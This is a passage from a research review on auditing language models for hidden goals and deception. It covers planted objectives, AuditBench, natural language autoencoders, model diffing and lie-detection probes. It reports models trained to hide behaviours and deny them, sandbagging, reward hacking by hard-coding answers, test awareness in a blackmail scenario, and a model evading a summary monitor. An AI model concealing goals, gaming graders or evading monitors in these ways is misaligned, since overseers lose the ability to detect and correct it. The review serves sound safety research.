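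All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes those behaviours easy to spot. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word can be active inside the model when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator only has to look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the training method also strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on a planted behaviour.

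Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an investigator then tests by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. A tool's suggestion is also more useful when nobody has noticed any behaviour to describe. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools could still help to scan large numbers of transcripts for something unusual.

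### Asking the model to predict itself

An investigator can also ask the model whether an edit would change its behaviour. Models that haven't been trained to answer such questions are bad at it. When Qwen3-8B had seen a user's opinion before judging a dispute, it claimed in every case that removing the opinion would change its verdict, even when removing it made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the model on about 37,000 claims from CHIVE, none of them about hints such as a user's opinion. After training, it said that removing the opinion would change the verdict for 82% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed and 9% of those it had not.

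The training probably did not teach Qwen to observe its own workings. On new claims, Qwen did about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the same transcripts. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weaker readers predict the behaviour, but they misled stronger readers because they were confident, specific and often wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the same pipeline to produce data from another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

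### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, to investigate behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader. In a blog post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the lack of uplift on CHIVE may not carry over to these investigations. First, most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. More sophisticated behaviour may have a clearer representation inside the model, which would make it easier for a tool to read. Second, system cards often contain claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded getting around a permission as legitimate, whereas CHIVE tests what would have happened if the prompt had been different.

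The post points out that those two kinds of claim differ less than they seem to. Learning that the model thought its action was legitimate is reassuring only if it would have refrained had it thought otherwise, which is a claim about how it would behave in different circumstances. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence" and checking them with experiments on the prompt or the activations where possible. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool contributed.

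CHIVE's design also favours the transcript, because it selects behaviours whose causes can be removed by editing the prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, makes this point in a comment on a forum copy of the post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He considers the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but he never expected them to be most useful here. His example of a better use is detecting when a model refrains from serious harm because it has recognised a test, but doesn't write this down. To check that by experiment, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which the model could, for example, kill someone, and such scenarios are very hard to build. But in those cases researchers also have no known answer to check the tool's output against.

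## Can auditors with these tools find a goal planted in a language model?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an early test of auditors and their tools, a 2025 exercise in which four teams searched a language model for a concealed objective. Later benchmarks have repeated the test on dozens of models, with AI agents in place of the human teams.

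### A concealed objective and four teams

The model in the exercise was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its planted objective was to write whatever a reward model would score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they make mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers planted the goal. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious paper from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to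 hide that it was doing so. The model also acted on biases it had not been rewarded for following, which suggests a single goal rather than 47 separate habits. Adding chocolate and leaving out advice to see a doctor have little in common apart from the objective they serve, so this model represents a misaligned goal much better than Pando's decision trees do.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and failed to find the objective. The successful teams used SAEs, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and searched the training data, so their success does not show what the SAEs contributed.

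Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent, which they could run repeatedly with different tools. The agent succeeded when its SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training text left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search for training data that reveals the goal. A developer who has the data can search it directly, and a search would find nothing if the goal arose without any documents describing it.

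### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on many more models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Others flatter every user or cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers.

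The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. In use, every copy is told it is PRISM-4.

Many copies admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They collected confessions and had another language model remove the revealing parts. They trained half of the copies to imitate the edited replies. They trained the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions, and these copies confessed less often. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

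An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and wrote ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess described that behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
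| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which can bring out things it avoids as an assistant. The user-messages technique has the model write what the user might say next. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. Petri is an automated auditor that tries out preset scenarios, and honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make it more honest.

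The researchers tried five white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. On average, these changed the investigator's success as follows.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change from ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
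| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The white-box tools helped only on the easiest models. On the hardest group (last row), nine of the 12 tools, white-box or not, did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion leads mainly because it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. This is unsurprising, since a model trained to continue documents about its own behaviour may simply write another one.

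In a few cases, a white-box tool made a big difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with scaffolded text completion, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools exposed the model that was kind to Anthropic researchers. When that model had to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator noticed the pattern.

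The comparison may be unfair to the white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic questions, while the investigator could direct the scaffolded tools to specific topics. A bias that appears only in discussions of legislation may leave little trace in answers to generic questions. The results therefore compare particular tools and do not settle how much an auditor could learn from a model's internals.

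AuditBench also has no innocent models, and it doesn't penalize an investigator with ten guesses for getting nine wrong. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models. They asked a team to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. After it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

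### Why good evidence may not help

While building their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing.

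Other tools misled the investigator. Investigators with the Petri transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those without, and half of them pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they did not have. The investigator saw that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its time investigating the false confession.

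Even relevant evidence can be hard to turn into a hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The link to hard-coded answers would be obvious to someone who already suspected them, but the investigator missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also misread evidence in plain text. Petri's summaries described one model becoming steadily more cheerful over a conversation, but the investigator took this for sycophancy.

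An engineer with a failing case has less trouble here, because she can ask whether each feature could have caused it. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less scaffolding.

### Training a model to report its habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained models to report what they had learned. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known planted behaviour. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model built from the same base and ask the same questions.

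With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But AuditBench reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead could be as small as one percentage point.

They also tried the adapter on an open replica of the model with the 52 biases. In answers to 100 questions, the replica disclosed 16 of its biases with the adapter and 2 without. None of the answers mentioned trying to score well with reward models. An auditor would have learned about the chocolate and some other habits, but not the goal that connects them.

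The adapter also produces many false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially common when they attached the adapter to the original Llama.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, one of the tools that added nothing to the transcript on CHIVE, have had more success with the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation as $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error

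$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to the smallest error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

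where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

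The two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half of the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

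Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and a statement that recurs at neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for statements about the text, because there is no similar way to check statements about a model's intentions.

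### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the model with the 52 biases to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known reward-model errors, so listing the habits was not enough. For this task, the researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and an SAE on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents.

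Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without that autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found a description of the model's activations that called adding chocolate a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

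The autoencoder made agents better at finding a planted goal by helping them see what the model's habits had in common, which the introspection adapter had missed. It did not help them find many more of the individual habits. Agents with the autoencoder still failed more than five times out of six, even though two features of the test made their task easier.

The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the objective. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

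The verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the Oxford documents too. Its description of reward-model bias may have come from that training rather than from the activation. The clue would help an auditor either way, but if it came from training, it is weak evidence that the audited model was representing the objective when it added the chocolate.

Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The autoencoder did not help them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse. They assumed the fault came from the later stages and spent their time looking there.

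### A bug and a suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote anything in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

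This was ordinary debugging. The researchers had failing cases, found a possible cause in the descriptions, and could check it by looking at the data.

They had no comparable way to check their other main finding, which concerned whether Opus 4.6 could tell it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, it did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, that behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do outside one.

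To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random words from each of the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activations there. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to a test. According to Anthropic, 16% of responses were test-aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

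Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of suspicion responded as expected to changes that should affect it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests. Steering the model towards activations associated with being tested raised it, and steering the other way lowered it.

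These checks support comparisons between tests but not the percentages themselves, because sampling 100 words instead of 50 would raise them. On the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the sample usually missed the few sentences that did so. The results also don't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, and on CHIVE these descriptions did not help predict such effects.

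### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An engineer localizing a regression compares the new version of a model with the old one. An auditor can do the same if an earlier version exists that did not have the suspected goal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how revealing this can be. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions:

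$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{new}} - h_j^{\text{old}}\big]$$

$\bar\delta_j$ contains information about the fine-tuning, even though the web text has nothing to do with it. When the researchers translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words, they got "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. Adding the difference to the new model's activations made it write text like its training data, whatever the prompt.

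An agent based on GPT-5 investigated 33 fine-tuned models. When it had the differences in activations between the original and fine-tuned versions and could ask each version five questions, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the differences earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

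A simpler comparison uses only the models' output scores. For each word $v$ that could follow a text $x$, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old model's score from the new model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

They record the 100 words with the largest increases at each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 texts, then count which words appear most often. A word can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it in that context.

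Kocher and colleagues applied this to the open replica of the model with 52 biases. The top of the list included "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and they could link words on the list to at least a third of the biases. One bias is against a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. They got the list from a single pass, without asking the model about anything.

An auditor would have learned less from the list than this suggests, because the researchers already knew the biases when they matched words to them. For instance, they linked "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, but someone who saw only the word might have thought that the model had trained on mathematics. The list also depends on which texts the researchers used. Words for colours, which belong to a bias about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

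As with single models, examining internals does not always help when comparing two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing the differences in behaviour between two versions of a model did about as well as an SAE-based method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a relative of the SAE to compare models with different designs, and presents this as a first step that other methods must follow up.

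An auditor may not have an earlier version of the model without the planted goal. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use other companies' models for comparison instead. They train one shared set of features on four models, use it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, and train a separate SAE on whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct. They tested this by planting objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs, three on a Mistral model and three on a Qwen model. An ordinary SAE and a pairwise comparison both failed this test on the Mistral model.

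The method also found a group of features in Qwen that nobody had planted. These features, absent from the four models in the panel, were for text that justifies emergency powers and media shutdowns during unrest, and steering with them changed how Qwen wrote about politics. This shows that Qwen differs from those four models, but its developers may have intended the difference, and the four may all share faults.

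Comparing two versions of a model can also miss a goal that was already present in the older one, because subtracting one version from the other can remove it. Shenoy and colleagues found a related effect when they planted a behaviour in the base model before training their adapter. The adapter got the model to report that behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted it afterwards.

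### Are planted goals easier to read?

Most of these successes come from models that researchers fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes models unrealistically easy to interpret. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error slightly by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values. The fine-tuned model then did worse on its fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a kind of overfitting.

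Mixing even one ordinary text into the fine-tuning for every ten specialised ones clearly weakened the trace. With equal amounts, the agent on average no longer identified even the general subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left few traces or none. A goal that arises during such training would probably be hard to find this way.

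Diff Mining beat the activation method at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two ordinary texts for each specialised one. This shows only that Diff Mining can find a subject in diluted training data. A goal learned from rewards for many different tasks may have no single subject and no characteristic words to list.

The model with the 52 biases is also unusual because its training documents named and explained its objective. When the autoencoder described chocolate in a recipe as a known reward-model bias, it used a phrase from that training. The CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level without any text describing that goal. A language model that learned a goal through trial and error might represent it in a form that is harder to put into words. AuditBench offers some support for this, since white-box tools did better on models trained on documents about their behaviour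 than on models trained only on demonstrations of it.

Planting can also make a goal harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained to resist questions about their behaviour, and a model that acquired a goal by accident might not have had that training. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about their underperforming models, which learned directly when to give worse answers without needing to reason about it first. A model that worked out its own reasons for underperforming might reveal them in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the planted models could not do.

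Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of model with planted behaviours best predicts how hard future systems will be to audit, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of AuditBench model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours.

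## What do probes for deception and cheating detect?

Auditors usually can't name a planted goal before they find it. Deception and cheating are easier to name, so researchers can collect examples of them and train a probe to tell them from honest behaviour. Running a probe takes little extra compute because it reads activations that the model already computes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that nobody can trust a model's safety tests without a reliable way to detect deception, and that methods using the model's internals are more promising than methods that read only its output. Whether probes can detect deception reliably depends on what they respond to, and a high score on a test set isn't enough to show what that is.

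### From pairs of examples to an alarm

A deception probe starts from contrasting examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model makes simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale, after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the honest examples produce the activations (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the dishonest ones produce (4, 3) and (6, 3). The averages are (2, 2) and (5, 3). Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives the direction $d = (3, 1)$, and the score of any activation $h$ is

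$$s(h) = d \cdot h = 3h_1 + h_2$$

The average honest example scores 8 and the average dishonest one scores 18. This difference-in-means method is the simplest way to get a linear probe. Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which adjusts the direction until it separates the two groups as well as possible.

Researchers often score a whole reply by averaging over its tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. They usually use ordinary traffic to set the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If 99 of 100 replies to everyday requests score 13 or less and the other scores 15, a threshold of 13 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new reply with an average activation of (4, 2) scores 14, so it sets off the alarm.

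When deception is rare, most alarms are false even at this rate. If 10 replies in 10,000 are deceptive and the probe catches seven of them, it also flags about 100 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 15 is right. A probe is therefore more useful as a low-compute filter than as the final test of whether a reply is deceptive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews and an agent that investigates.

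### Models with a planted trigger

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The probes needed only two training texts, neither of which contained code or dates. In both texts, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic took the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations at the last token, and used the resulting direction to score coding questions before the model answered them. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 99.3%.

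The probe was apparently responding to whether the model was about to write vulnerable code, rather than simply to the year. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. It also did not separate them in the original Claude 2, which had no planted trigger.

The question about helpfulness may have had little to do with this success. Probes built from pairs in which one answer was an obvious falsehood reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did badly, the best reached 95.3%. A real monitor could not have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts trigger the behaviour, but the signal must be very strong if one random direction in a thousand works this well. The researchers also found that activations for coding questions varied most along a direction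 that seemed to match the presence of the trigger.

Anthropic warns that this strength may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the trigger. That is more plausible because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activations. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such dominant signal.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Several later studies use a deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained it on true and false statements of fact, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B with a logistic regression on the activations after layer 22.

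Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens across those replies exceed. With the correct threshold, the share of deceptive replies the probe caught in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

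A few short replies can cause this kind of gap. Suppose 98 replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 5, and two replies have 10 tokens each, all scoring about 15. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.1% of the pool, so the pooled threshold can be well below 15. Both short replies then set off the alarm, so 2% of replies are flagged, twice the intended rate.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested whether detectors that catch lies told on instruction also catch lies that a model learned to tell in training. To produce lies on instruction, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and added one of 64 prompts that induce lying. To produce learned lies, they fine-tuned 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One of these models treats every user as a woman. For example, it gives the speaker feminine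 endings when it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. But when asked directly, it claims to have no information about the user's gender.

The researchers compared three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning. The first was the 2025 probe. For the second, their own, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes or no answer. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and measured how strongly it leaned towards yes or no on each. The table gives median results for lies the models were instructed to tell and lies they learned to tell in training.

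| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, learned | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. The 2025 probe scores almost 0.5 on learned lies, although its AUROC is 0.75. This can happen with the invented probe if it scores two honest answers 6 and 9 and two lies 8 and 10. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. But no answer reaches the threshold of 13, so the probe clears both honest answers and misses both lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A threshold set on everyday requests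 can be wrong for questions about a model's own conduct.

The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The 2025 probe was still at chance when a Qwen model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so it probably doesn't respond to this sort of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the signal it relies on. A language model that judged the written reasoning did much better than the probes on learned lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden knowledge, which favours a judge that reads reasoning.

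Cooney and colleagues report similar results on *Liars' Bench*, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of instructed and learned lies. Both older detectors came close to chance in many of its settings. Cooney and colleagues also doubt that the test models in such studies were all lying. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and for most found limited evidence that the model held the belief it was contradicting. If a model didn't hold that belief, it wasn't lying, and a lie detector that doesn't flag it is correct, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

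### Deciding what counts as a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider the main obstacle to building deception detectors to be the difficulty of telling whether a model is deceiving strategically, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently if the opponent could see the cards. One reply from a language model rarely shows which of these it resembles. For example, models that write vulnerable code when told the year is 2024 could be following a plan or merely reacting to the date.

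Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues are not sure whether a deception detector should flag this, though they think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

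Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or engineers. Gemini may have been writing a liar's dialogue, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone, so a probe trained on such replies may learn to detect fiction. The insider-trading scenario, in which GPT-4 misled its manager, has the same ambiguity because its prompt assigns the model the role of a trading bot.

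A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept saying it was Qwen even when they tried to get it to stop. With MASK prompts, a message telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the role. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini represented as its identity. If so, someone who labels "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini normally gives another name would be training a probe on a statement the model represents as true.

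A user announced plans to make a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer to a question about viruses. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer, then explained that it was meant to disrupt the plan. The usual rule compares a model's answer with the one it gives without pressure, so this counts as deception even though Gemma was open about it.

Labeling examples by the model's written reasoning avoids much of this guesswork, because a stated intention to mislead usually makes the case clear. But every positive example then contains talk of misleading someone, so a probe can score well by detecting that talk rather than deception itself. Such a probe might miss deceptive replies without this reasoning, where a probe would be most useful.

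Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. For one kind of flattery, in which a model judges its own earlier statement, 46% changed.

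Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned language models as detectors instead of probes, but their results are relevant to both. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability transferred well to models that played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on false statements of fact did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors had learned what each setting looks like rather than anything lies have in common. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

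### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means getting a good score from an automatic grader without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. These rates may be high partly because the definition is broad. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution against instructions, which is plainly cheating. They also include recognising that a task is a test and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model can do while still solving the problem honestly.

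Goodfire built its probes from a direction it found by taking the difference in means between simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and that they work well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

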